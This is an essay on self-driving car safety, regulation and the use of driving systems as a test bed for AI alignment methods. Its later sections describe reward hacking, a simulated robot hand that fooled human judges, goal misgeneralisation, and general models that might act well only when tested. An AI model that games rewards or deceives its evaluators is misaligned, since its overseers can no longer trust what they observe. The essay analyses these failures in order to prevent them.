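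RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND examined. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. In the second, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and reach 80% of miles in 30 years because people trust them sooner. By 2070, early release saves 1.1 million lives and waiting saves 580,000.

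A simple sum shows where the difference comes from:

lives saved = Σ (yearly deaths without driverless cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in risk)

In a simple model where yearly deaths are constant and self-driving cars' share of driving and safety rise linearly, waiting saves 51% as many lives as early release. RAND's figures give 53%, so the simple model is close enough to experiment with.

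Early release would keep about three quarters of its advantage even if developers learned nothing from it. In this scenario, the cars stay 10% safer until 2040, when a software update makes them 90% safer, the same year they would have reached that level without early release. Most of the advantage remains because the cars already drive 40% of all miles by 2040 and the update improves them all at once. But if the released cars never became more than 10% safer, early release would save less than a quarter as many lives as waiting.

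The result therefore depends less on fast learning than on the assumptions that many people will buy cars only slightly safer than human drivers and that developers can upgrade older cars. Adoption has been much slower than in the first scenario. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025.

Kalra and Groves expected release to speed up learning, since more miles expose the software to more situations. Waymo's experience partly supports this, because field monitoring revealed faults that earlier tests had missed. But learning doesn't grow in proportion to the fleet. If a fault already appears 20 times a week, a fleet ten times larger will produce 200 examples a week, and engineers may need only the first few. The extra cars mostly help with faults too rare for the smaller fleet to encounter.

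A company may also keep what it learns to itself, which *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology) calls a "privatization of learning". It describes the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a lorry in 2016 while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. Investigators could tell from the data that the car had not detected the lorry, but not why.

Kalra had earlier raised the possibility of releasing cars that are not yet as safe as human drivers, if early use would improve them quickly. This is much riskier than releasing cars that are already slightly safer than human drivers, because each year without improvement would cause additional deaths instead of preventing a few. Kalra also warned that companies might make their cars only as safe as a standard requires. A standard that rises over time would reduce that problem.

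### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 40 mph, the car was then roughly 100 metres away and could have stopped in a third of that distance. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

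When the software finally detected the emergency, it waited one second before responding. The engineers had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking. They had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while their own software was driving. They relied on the employee behind the wheel to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

If the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and the employee looked away, nothing would have stopped the car from hitting them. A hazard analysis would have examined this case. Uber had also recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's weak oversight.

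Herzberg's death illustrates the objection about consent. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) asks how far the people who bear a risk also decide on it and benefit from it. Herzberg bore the risk of Uber's test without choosing it or gaining anything from it, whereas a robotaxi passenger at least chooses the ride and gets somewhere. Human drivers also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, so consent can't be an absolute requirement for using a road. But Uber was running a test, and it could have restored the second employee or switched the factory brakes back on at little cost.

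Average figures can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose driverless cars cut deaths among car occupants from 25,000 a year to 17,500 but raise cyclists' deaths from 1,000 to 1,500. Total deaths fall by 7,000, but *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that society might still reject such a trade. Regulators can deal with this by requiring separate evidence for pedestrians, cyclists and other groups, although this evidence takes longer to collect because each group has fewer crashes.

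A bad crash can also delay the benefits of safer cars. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% a month after Herzberg's death. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months. RAND acknowledges that a backlash could halt the whole industry, and Kalra concluded that the cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the simple version of the model, a backlash that delayed adoption by about 15 years would cancel the advantage of early release.

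Public trust in self-driving cars depends on more than how many deaths they cause. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed public comments on San Francisco's paid robotaxi service. People complained of erratic driving and broken traffic rules, and the study identified conflicts with emergency vehicles as an especially emotional subject. A company that tracks only its crash rate could miss most of these complaints.

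### Safety cases

A safety case is a compromise between releasing a car to see what happens and waiting for proof. The developer states a claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix", and breaks it into smaller claims. The developer must then explain why the smaller claims together support the main one, and give evidence for each, such as test results, a proof or a record of earlier driving.

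For school buses, one smaller claim might be that the car stays put while a bus's stop arm is out. The argument for it could be that the car detects the arm, gives it priority over keeping traffic moving, and gets correct answers from remote assistants when it is unsure. Spelling out the argument shows that it depends on people as well as software, so testing the software alone would not be enough.

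UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is built around such cases. It lists subjects a developer has to consider, from sensor faults to maintenance, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a driving test. It calls for an independent assessment of the case and requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case has turned out to be wrong.

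Suppose the developer claims that remote assistants wrongly dismiss a school bus's signals no more than once in 10,000 questions. It checks 1,000 answers and finds two such mistakes. If the claim were true, a sample of that size would contain at most 0.1 mistakes on average, and the chance of two or more would be no higher than about half of one per cent. The claim is very probably false, and the developer can act before any child is hurt.

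These indicators make it easier to justify a release before the evidence is complete. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) proposes accepting less certainty at release if the developer has tested and engineered the car carefully, has a strong safety culture and commits to close monitoring afterwards. This seems reasonable as long as the developer actually stops when an indicator shows a problem, instead of arguing each time that the bad result doesn't count.

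Waymo has published the dozen criteria it uses to decide whether a software version is ready for release. They include predicted collision risk, how well the car avoids conflicts that others start, and its behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, as well as traffic rules, emergency services and blocking traffic. Keeping these separate is sensible, because a car could have an excellent crash rate and still drive past stopped school buses. But Waymo doesn't publish the results for each release, so outsiders can't tell what its reviewers knew about school buses when they approved the faulty August 2025 version.

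The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Independent reviewers can reduce this bias, especially if they can see the raw data and are free to publish what they find.

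### Approval in stages

A regulator could also approve a car gradually. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a system modelled on drug trials. They argued that ordinary vehicle standards don't work well for self-driving cars because they are written for a known context. An engineer can specify how quickly brakes must stop a car, but a self-driving car also has to recognise what situation it is in, and nobody can list every situation beforehand.

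Their system would approve the hardware and software together with the conditions of use. A delivery truck that follows a few fixed routes would need a new approval before it could deliver to any address in the city, even if nobody changed a line of its code. Testing would go through three phases:

- In early testing, developers use simulation and closed tracks to find out where the vehicle fails.
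- In transitional testing, they take it onto real roads under close supervision, starting with easy conditions and deliberately moving to harder ones.
- In confirmatory testing, they measure how reliable it is in ordinary use, at first with trained engineers supervising.

The regulator would keep monitoring the vehicle after approval and could order changes. London and Danks would give little weight to a claim such as two million miles without an accident unless the company could show what the vehicle had encountered during those miles.

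They accept that this would slow some development, and that the industry might come to dominate its regulator. They also concede that confirmatory testing is an experiment on people who haven't agreed to it, unlike patients in a drug trial. They answer that some learning has to happen on real roads, and that a regulator with the power to stop a test can act for the public. Such a regulator would not have given Herzberg a choice about being exposed to the test, but if it had examined Uber's plans, it might have asked why the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off.

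A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but a developer may change a driverless car's software every few weeks. If each change needed a full new review, fixes would be very slow.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks they could bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but other changes may need a new application.

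A similar plan for a driverless car might let the developer retrain its cone detector on new images if the new version passed a fixed set of tests and did no worse on any other type of object. Driving in snow for the first time would need a new approval. The difficult cases would be changes that look routine but alter how other parts of the software behave. Waymo's new prediction method from August 2025 might well have counted as routine, so the plan would also need tests of the whole car.

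Staged oversight could also suit an AI system that prescribes medicine. Suppose a state lets such a system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the system's decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

These numbers are small. If doctors found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate of such mistakes was below about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the limit would be about 0.6%. That may be good enough if the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, since most mistakes should be minor and reversible. The same schedule would be far too short for a system that prescribed heart medicines or drove a car.

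### What the law requires

US federal law requires little before a self-driving car is released. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no federal standard yet covers how self-driving software drives, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company that wants to leave out required equipment, such as a brake pedal, can apply for an exemption, which RAND says requires evidence of equivalent safety. The exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. A car that has all the required equipment needs no exemption, whatever software drives it. States can require more, and California requires permits for testing and for driverless service.

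Federal oversight comes mostly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls, but this may change. The government is developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to ask the public how to measure driving skills with objective, repeatable tests. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026) work on the same problem in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combining a kind of driving test with a traffic simulation that measures how often the car gets into danger.

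The government is also loosening some rules, and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The two policies are compatible, since a car with no human driver doesn't need a brake pedal, but the government is proposing to remove the old rule before its replacement exists. In the meantime, officials are relying partly on persuasion, and have urged developers to keep their cars out of the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

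The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving systems in June 2026. Before release, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible tests and a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After release, it must monitor the cars, report safety problems and keep recorded data available. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). However, the draft that Sidley analysed set no numerical target, so regulators could disagree about what counts as competent.

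The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements with different effects. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including Japan, Britain and EU members, recognise one another's approvals, and the rules should take effect there in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and leaves each country to write its own law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

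In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. EU rules from 2022 let authorities approve fully automated vehicles after assessing the manufacturer's safety management and tests. Approval originally covered up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Manufacturers must report safety problems after approval. Once the UN rules take effect, the EU can adopt them as requirements or as an alternative to its own rules (European Commission, 2025).

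Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a car can legally drive itself. The car must meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than the average driver in RAND's calculation. The authorised company becomes responsible for how the car drives, and it can commit a crime by hiding safety information. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then.

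China has relied on permits for pilot programs in particular places while it writes national rules. By June 2026, a draft mandatory standard was awaiting approval, according to Wang (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The draft adds detailed requirements for Level 4 systems and for Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. It also strengthens user training and information, as Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported.

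These countries also differ in how they control updates. An American company can change its driving software without asking the federal government first. Since 2021, China has required manufacturers to get approval before adding or updating self-driving functions online. In Europe, a separate UN regulation requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing updates. If an update could affect something the authority approved, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before installing it.

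Waymo's school bus fault shows the drawbacks of requiring approval for every update and of requiring it for none. At the rate Waymo was receiving citations before the repair, a four-week review of it would have allowed six or seven more. But a review of the August release might have caught the fault before it reached the road. A regulator could therefore let companies install restrictions and narrow repairs immediately, and check them afterwards. It could require approval before a release that changes how the car predicts or plans, or that lets it drive somewhere new.

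## Alignment methods tried on driving and other narrow systems

Staged approval and controlled updates can make a particular car safer. Some alignment researchers hope to use narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, to develop methods that will also work on far more capable AI.

### The case for a test bed

The strongest argument for testing alignment methods on self-driving cars is that the cars already have some of the problems those methods are meant to solve. Designers must express what they want as rules or scores, which they can get wrong. The cars meet situations missing from their training data, and the people supervising them lose concentration. Most failures are visible and do limited harm, so researchers can try a method, watch it fail and try another. And if a method can't make a car do what its designers want, it probably won't work on a far more capable system.

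In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Companies later used much the same technique to turn language models into assistants. The early experiments also showed that the technique could reward behavior that only looked right to the human judges. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

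But one success doesn't tell us how often methods carry over. Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of working on highly capable AI. Its chance of working on cars is 95% if it would work on highly capable AI and 50% if it wouldn't. A success on cars then raises the 10% to only about 17%, while a failure lowers it to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test bed may be better for discarding bad methods than for confirming good ones.

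### Turning what people want into a score

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula called a reward function scores the results. The training program then adjusts the software to earn higher scores. The reward function is therefore a kind of specification, and if it mistakenly rewards bad driving, successful training can produce a car that drives badly.

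Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for such mistakes and applied them to 19 publications on driving. One of the reward functions came from the researchers who introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

*r* = Δ*d* + 0.05Δ*v* − 0.00002Δ*c* − 2Δ*s* − 2Δ*o*

Here Δ*d* is the progress in metres, Δ*v* the gain in speed in km/h and Δ*c* the collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms penalise overlap with the pavement and the other lane.

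One of the checks compares two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way. In the first, the car drives half of a one-kilometre route and then crashes. It earns 500 points for distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, then loses 2 for veering into the other lane and 0.00002 for the collision, for a total of about 501. In the second, the car stays parked and scores 0. The collision penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger for the first trip to score below the second.

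Getting the order right isn't enough, because the size of the penalty also determines how much risk is worth taking. A completed trip scores 1,003. If *W* is the penalty for a total crash and *p* is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking score the same on average when

1,003*p* + (501 − *W*)(1 − *p*) = 0

With a penalty of 1,000 points, this happens at about one completed trip for every two crashes, or one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate very roughly that drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers crash once per 2,000 km. The penalty would have to be about 2 million points to rule out driving worse than that.

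The full set of checks, with the results for the driving papers, is as follows:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane's centre, instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 scored the crash above parking |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores above parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 |
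| Loopholes | The software earns points through unwanted behaviour | Nothing catastrophic; one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | No points for something people care about, such as a smooth ride | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms penalise the same harm, such as crash damage and repair bills | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the points until the software drives well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
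| Incomplete description | A paper omits part of the scoring or set-up | 9 of 10 |

These were research systems, mostly in simulation, and one of the nine was a racing game where crashes hurt nobody. The results are thus weak evidence about the cars that companies operate today. But they show how easily specialists can specify a goal that nobody wants, even for a task as familiar as driving.

Knox and colleagues accept that a huge crash penalty can teach an untrained driving system never to leave its parking space. To avoid this, they suggest starting with software that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

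Adjusting the points by trial and error applies the iterative approach to the specification. The designer watches the software drive, changes a weight when it does something they dislike, and trains it again. This removes the failures that appear during the tests, which is probably why the review found no spectacular loopholes. But the final numbers may suit only the training program and streets used in those tests. Calculating the score of a crash by hand takes a few minutes, requires no driving, and would have caught an error that repeated testing left in place.

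Designing a good reward function is much harder than finding flaws in one. Suppose a designer awards points for the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, to avoid arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk of death would cost about 13 cents a mile, which a designer could weigh against the value of the passenger's time.

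A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found that most researchers were still adding reward terms together, often with hand-tuned weights. It recommended ranking the rules instead, so that no amount of comfort could make up for a crash. The ranking still has to be correct. Waymo's cars passed school buses because the software ranked two aims in the wrong order. But such an error is easier to see and fix in a ranking than in a set of weights.

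Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating reward functions apart from the eight checks, and considered some of those impractical to do by hand for realistic driving. This limits what the checks could do for general-purpose models. It is easy to rank crashing as worse than staying parked, but much harder to list the pairs of outcomes that would reveal a flaw in the score for "give helpful advice".

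### Learning the score from human choices

Instead of writing a reward function, developers can estimate one from people's choices, as Christiano and colleagues did. A person looks at two possible drives and picks the better one. The usual model assumes that the probability of choosing drive A over drive B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r_A* − *r_B*))

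If people choose A over the alternative three times out of four, A's score is about 1.1 points higher than the alternative's. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict these scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the driving software to earn high scores.

Developers have begun applying learning from human preferences to real driving data. In 2025 Waymo published a collection of rare road situations for which people had rated several possible paths, and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto described a path-generating network it had fine-tuned on human preferences about driving style. This approach suits decisions such as how closely to follow a cyclist before overtaking, where people recognise good driving but would struggle to write a formula for it.

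However, asking people to choose between outcomes is a poor way to learn how much risk a car should take. Suppose people prefer a completed trip to a parked car 95% of the time, which puts the trip 2.9 points above parking. They also prefer the parked car to a crash in all 1,000 comparisons. From this, a developer can be 95% confident only that a crash is at least 5.8 points below parking. If a crash were scored at that limit, driving would score higher than parking as long as the car completed more than two trips per crash. The car could therefore be far more dangerous than a human driver, even though the raters unanimously preferred parking to crashing.

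The developer could ask people to compare risks instead, such as one crash in 10,000 trips against one in 100,000, but most people have little intuition for such numbers. It could also set the crash penalty separately, or constrain the learned software with a fixed safety rule. Language models have the same problem. Every rater may reject an answer that explains how to make a poison, but their choices don't establish how rare such answers must be. The problem comes from the mathematics of the method, so the lesson from driving applies even if language models don't resemble cars.

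Learned reward functions are also hard to check because, as Knox and colleagues point out, measuring their accuracy requires already knowing the true reward function. Developers can still apply the eight checks, which would at least catch a reward function that ranks crashing above parking.

### Carrying a goal into new situations

Software trained with a correct score may still learn the wrong goal if it trains on too narrow a range of situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained player often ran past it to the end. The player was still skilled at the game, but it was pursuing a goal that had only coincided with the intended one during training.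 Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less likely, but a designer would have to suspect the coincidence to know to do this.

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rebecca Gorman started a company called Aligned AI to work on this problem. In March 2022 Armstrong described extending values from one context to another as "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The company planned to sell alignment for limited AI systems first, then apply the same methods to powerful ones. Owners of ordinary software would presumably pay for programs that became cautious in unfamiliar situations, so the company could earn money from the research before it was complete.

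The company called its method concept extrapolation. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* illustrates it with a program trained to distinguish lions from huskies, using photographs in which every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow. The program may be sorting the animals or the backgrounds, because both fit the labels perfectly. The two explanations would lead to different labels for a photograph of a husky in a desert. The method first generates several explanations that fit the training data, then chooses a safe one, asking a person if necessary.

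Real images have far more than two possible explanations. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Filan, Armstrong described images of two identical digits, one above the other. A program could read the upper digit, the lower one or any curve within them. New unlabelled images help narrow down the possibilities. If they contain a zero above a one, the upper and lower digits differ, and the program needs to treat them as separate explanations. Published methods of this kind train one network to give several answers, which must all fit the labelled images but differ on the new ones.

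In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tested concept extrapolation on a problem from an old, probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days, and it sorted new images largely by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled images to find a second explanation, which separated tanks from forests. A person could tell which explanation was right from just two images on which they disagreed. The paper illustrates the result with about 30 images and gives no accuracy figure.

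Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an ordinary player on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped right got it in 55.5%, so the trained player was mostly finding coins that lay in its path.

The company's own player first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving points. Its algorithm produced two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person chose one by picking between two images. After further training towards the chosen goal, the player got the coin in 71.7% of levels. A player that pursued both goals, without the human choice, got it in 65.4%.

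This is modest progress on a real problem. The improved player still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the ordinary player, it could also practise in levels with the coin in new places, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at getting around those levels. The algorithm was proprietary, which made it hard for others to repeat the result or find out where the method fails.

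Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* on hopes of using the method in self-driving cars and robots, and connected it to Elaine Herzberg's death, writing that Uber's software had learned to recognise crossings instead of pedestrians. That account doesn't fit the NTSB's findings well, because the software had detected Herzberg in time to stop. A better concept of a pedestrian might have helped, but so would keeping a record of her movement or removing the delay before braking.

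The method would also have to work much faster on a road. The CoinRun player needed 50 new levels. Armstrong told Kahn that about half as many gave good results and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero. A car that meets a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road can't explore 50 similar scenes before deciding what its designers meant.

When Aligned AI announced its plan in 2022, one alignment researcher liked the direction but worried that urgent problems with customers' products would distract the company from problems specific to general AI. Gorman argued for a business because leading laboratories might adopt alignment research on their own, but everyone else building AI would need a way to get it. Another reader suggested bundling alignment with privacy and bias services, which companies already knew they wanted.

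Both concerns turned out to be reasonable. The company later offered tools that measured and reduced gender bias in language models, for which it won a prize in 2023, according to Silicon Canals' *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*. It had also released a program that checks users' prompts for attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and it was still working on such filters in January 2025. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reported blocking 99.8% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in a test that repeated forbidden requests with random changes to capital letters and punctuation.

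The company did move from limited systems to general-purpose models, but with a different method. Its filter screens what goes into a model, while concept extrapolation was meant to give the model better goals, so the filter's success is little evidence that the original plan works.

Asked how he would know the problem was solved, Armstrong had said he would need theorems about the algorithm and an understanding of its inner workings, and that behaviour alone would not be enough. He compared this to planning the moon landing, when engineers could test the separate manoeuvres and use physics to connect them before anyone had landed. Tests on simple systems would be one part of the evidence, along with theory and determined attempts to break the method.

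This is close to a safety case, and is a sensible way to use a test bed. But Armstrong also told Filan that the difficulty of extrapolating human values was "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one". The CoinRun result was experimental, with no accompanying theorem. By his own standard, it showed that the approach was worth pursuing but not whether it would work for powerful AI.

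### Learning from data and learning in the field

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) propose a theoretical boundary between safe and dangerous ways of training AI, based on whether misalignment is strategic or agnostic. Strategic misalignment occurs when the software changes the world as part of maximising its reward. In agnostic misalignment, the software only fits the world as it finds it, and harm follows later as a side effect. They place most machine learning in the agnostic category and consider it safe in the limited sense that its misalignment is not strategic.

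Their main example of the danger is a company that sells cars that drive fairly well, then lets the fleet improve through reinforcement learning on real roads. The reward function penalises accidents, slow driving and jerky movement, but the designers forgot to include a reward for carrying passengers. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the speed limit, because passengers had been interrupting their smooth, fast trips.

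The formal version begins with an alignment verifier, a function *R_a* that looks at a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to people and 0 if it is not. A way of behaving is δ-aligned if

P(*R_a* = 1) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.001, a way of behaving is δ-aligned if at most one in a thousand of the sequences it produces is unacceptable. A reward function is aligned if every way of behaving that earns close to the maximum reward is δ-aligned.

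Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that this definition covers too much. For example, well-designed driverless cars might put professional drivers out of work and cause unrest, but that is a consequence of automation in general. They therefore introduce a buffered environment, such as a simulator, in which the software sees and does the same kinds of things as in the real world but can't affect it. A learner is non-strategic if it trains in this environment and its final behaviour there is δ-aligned.

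The first theorem covers learning from data, in which software fits a fixed set of examples, such as labeled photographs. A prediction about one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. The verifier checks only the examples, so its result doesn't depend on what the software predicts. If the examples are acceptable, the software counts as non-strategic.

The second theorem covers reinforcement learning in a simulator. It assumes that a person who watches a simulated sequence can always tell whether it is acceptable. If that person watches at least

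ln(1/ν) / δ

randomly chosen sequences and accepts them all, the behaviour is δ-aligned with a confidence of 1 − ν. For 95% confidence that fewer than one drive in a thousand is unacceptable, the person has to watch about 3,000 drives. For one in a million it is 3 million drives, and at a minute each this would take someone working 2,000 hours a year about 25 years. This is the same arithmetic as for miles without a death.

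The method depends mainly on its assumption about the human verifier. If people overlook half of the unacceptable drives, they have to watch twice as many, and no number is enough if they can't recognise a kind of harm at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and discovers that less intelligent people are happier. A reviewer reading the conversations would see only cheerful users. The researchers accept that the assumption may hold only in narrow applications, which is a reason to trust the method on cars but doubt that it will work for more general systems.

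The theorems are correct, but "safe" has a narrow meaning in them. If a car trained in a simulator without children hits a child, the learner is still non-strategic under these definitions, and the harm is a side effect of using it in the real world. This distinction is of little use to the people at risk. Waymo's school bus fault might well fall into the same category.

The first theorem is also weaker than it looks, because its verifier does not check the software's own predictions. The theorem would still apply to a language model that learned from ordinary text to write convincing instructions for fraud. It rules out only that the model changed the training text to make prediction easier.

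Today's general-purpose models fall only partly within these limits. They first learn from fixed data, but developers then train them by reinforcement learning on human ratings and on tasks such as writing software. Much of this training takes place in controlled environments, so the second theorem could apply if people could reliably judge the results. It is doubtful that they can for a program thousands of lines long, and even more doubtful if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, because the sequences people watch would then not represent its behaviour in use.

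Retraining on field data makes the boundary even less clear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put Netflix's recommendations in the agnostic category, since the software learned viewers' tastes from data and binge-watching came later. But viewers choose partly from what the system recommends, and their choices become the next training data. Each round of training may satisfy the first theorem while repeated retraining gradually changes what people watch.

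Most car companies collect data from the fleet, train new software elsewhere and test it before release. This avoids the most dangerous arrangement, in which cars adjust themselves overnight to earn more reward without engineers checking the new version first. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' approval could begin to influence what they approve of, and faster retraining would leave people less time to notice.

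The 2020 paper also had a practical purpose for its authors, whose company sells driving systems built largely by learning from data. Its definitions classify those systems as safe and rule out their riskiest possible successors. This commercial interest doesn't make the paper's warning wrong, because continuous reinforcement learning on public roads would expose people to unreviewed experiments even if the system didn't behave strategically.

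### What cars share with general AI and what they lack

Misstated goals, unfamiliar situations and inattentive overseers are problems for both self-driving cars and general-purpose models. Uber's safety driver was looking at her phone before the car hit and killed Herzberg, and a programmer who has approved an AI agent's last 500 commands may not read the next one carefully. Koopman has long argued that people are bad at supervising automation that works nearly all the time.

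Work on how people supervise self-driving cars could carry over quite directly to other AI systems. A robotaxi company could slip recordings with known answers into its remote assistants' work and measure how often they make mistakes. Airports do something similar by showing baggage screeners artificial images of weapons. An AI company could use the same method to test people who approve an agent's actions, and learn how their attention changes over a shift or as real errors become rarer. The error rates would differ, but both jobs depend on the same human limits.

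In 2023, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, drew broader lessons from self-driving cars. Among them were that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes, and that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it, because the world it learned from keeps changing. Waymo's record supports both. These lessons are about organisations, so a company that can't track what an update changed in a car will probably have trouble tracking what one changed in a language model.

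Self-driving cars lack two problems that many alignment researchers consider central. The first is that a system may behave well in a test in order to pass it. A driving system can't do this, because it predicts what pedestrians and other drivers will do but has no need to model the engineers who decide whether to release it. If a car stops correctly for 3,000 school buses in a realistic trial, engineers have good reason to expect it to stop for the next one in similar conditions. A general-purpose model may know how developers evaluate AI, so it could earn the same clean record either by behaving well in general or by behaving well only when tested.

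The simulated hand in 2017 shows that software can fool its judges without any model of them, because training rewarded whatever looked right on camera. Researchers can study this accidental deception in narrow systems, and adding a second camera might fix it. A system that understood its judges could deceive them deliberately by looking for whatever the second camera missed. Researchers can't usefully test defences against deliberate deception on a car that isn't capable of it.

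The second difference is that an AI agent with a computer can do more than a driving planner. A planner chooses only steering and speed, which is why Mobileye's researchers could prove things about following distances. An agent can write programs, send messages, spend money and set other agents to work. Engineers can filter a planner's commands before they reach the brakes, but nobody has a comparable formula for filtering out every harmful thing a person could do through a keyboard. Stopping is also usually an acceptable fallback for a car, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a hospital's records may leave them worse than before.

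Some alignment problems don't arise in cars, which limits the methods worth trying on them. Work on cars can still help develop methods for finding mistakes in a stated goal, asking for help in unfamiliar situations or keeping overseers alert, because cars do have those problems. A method for detecting whether a system is hiding its intentions has to be tested on a system that could have intentions.

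### Language models inside cars

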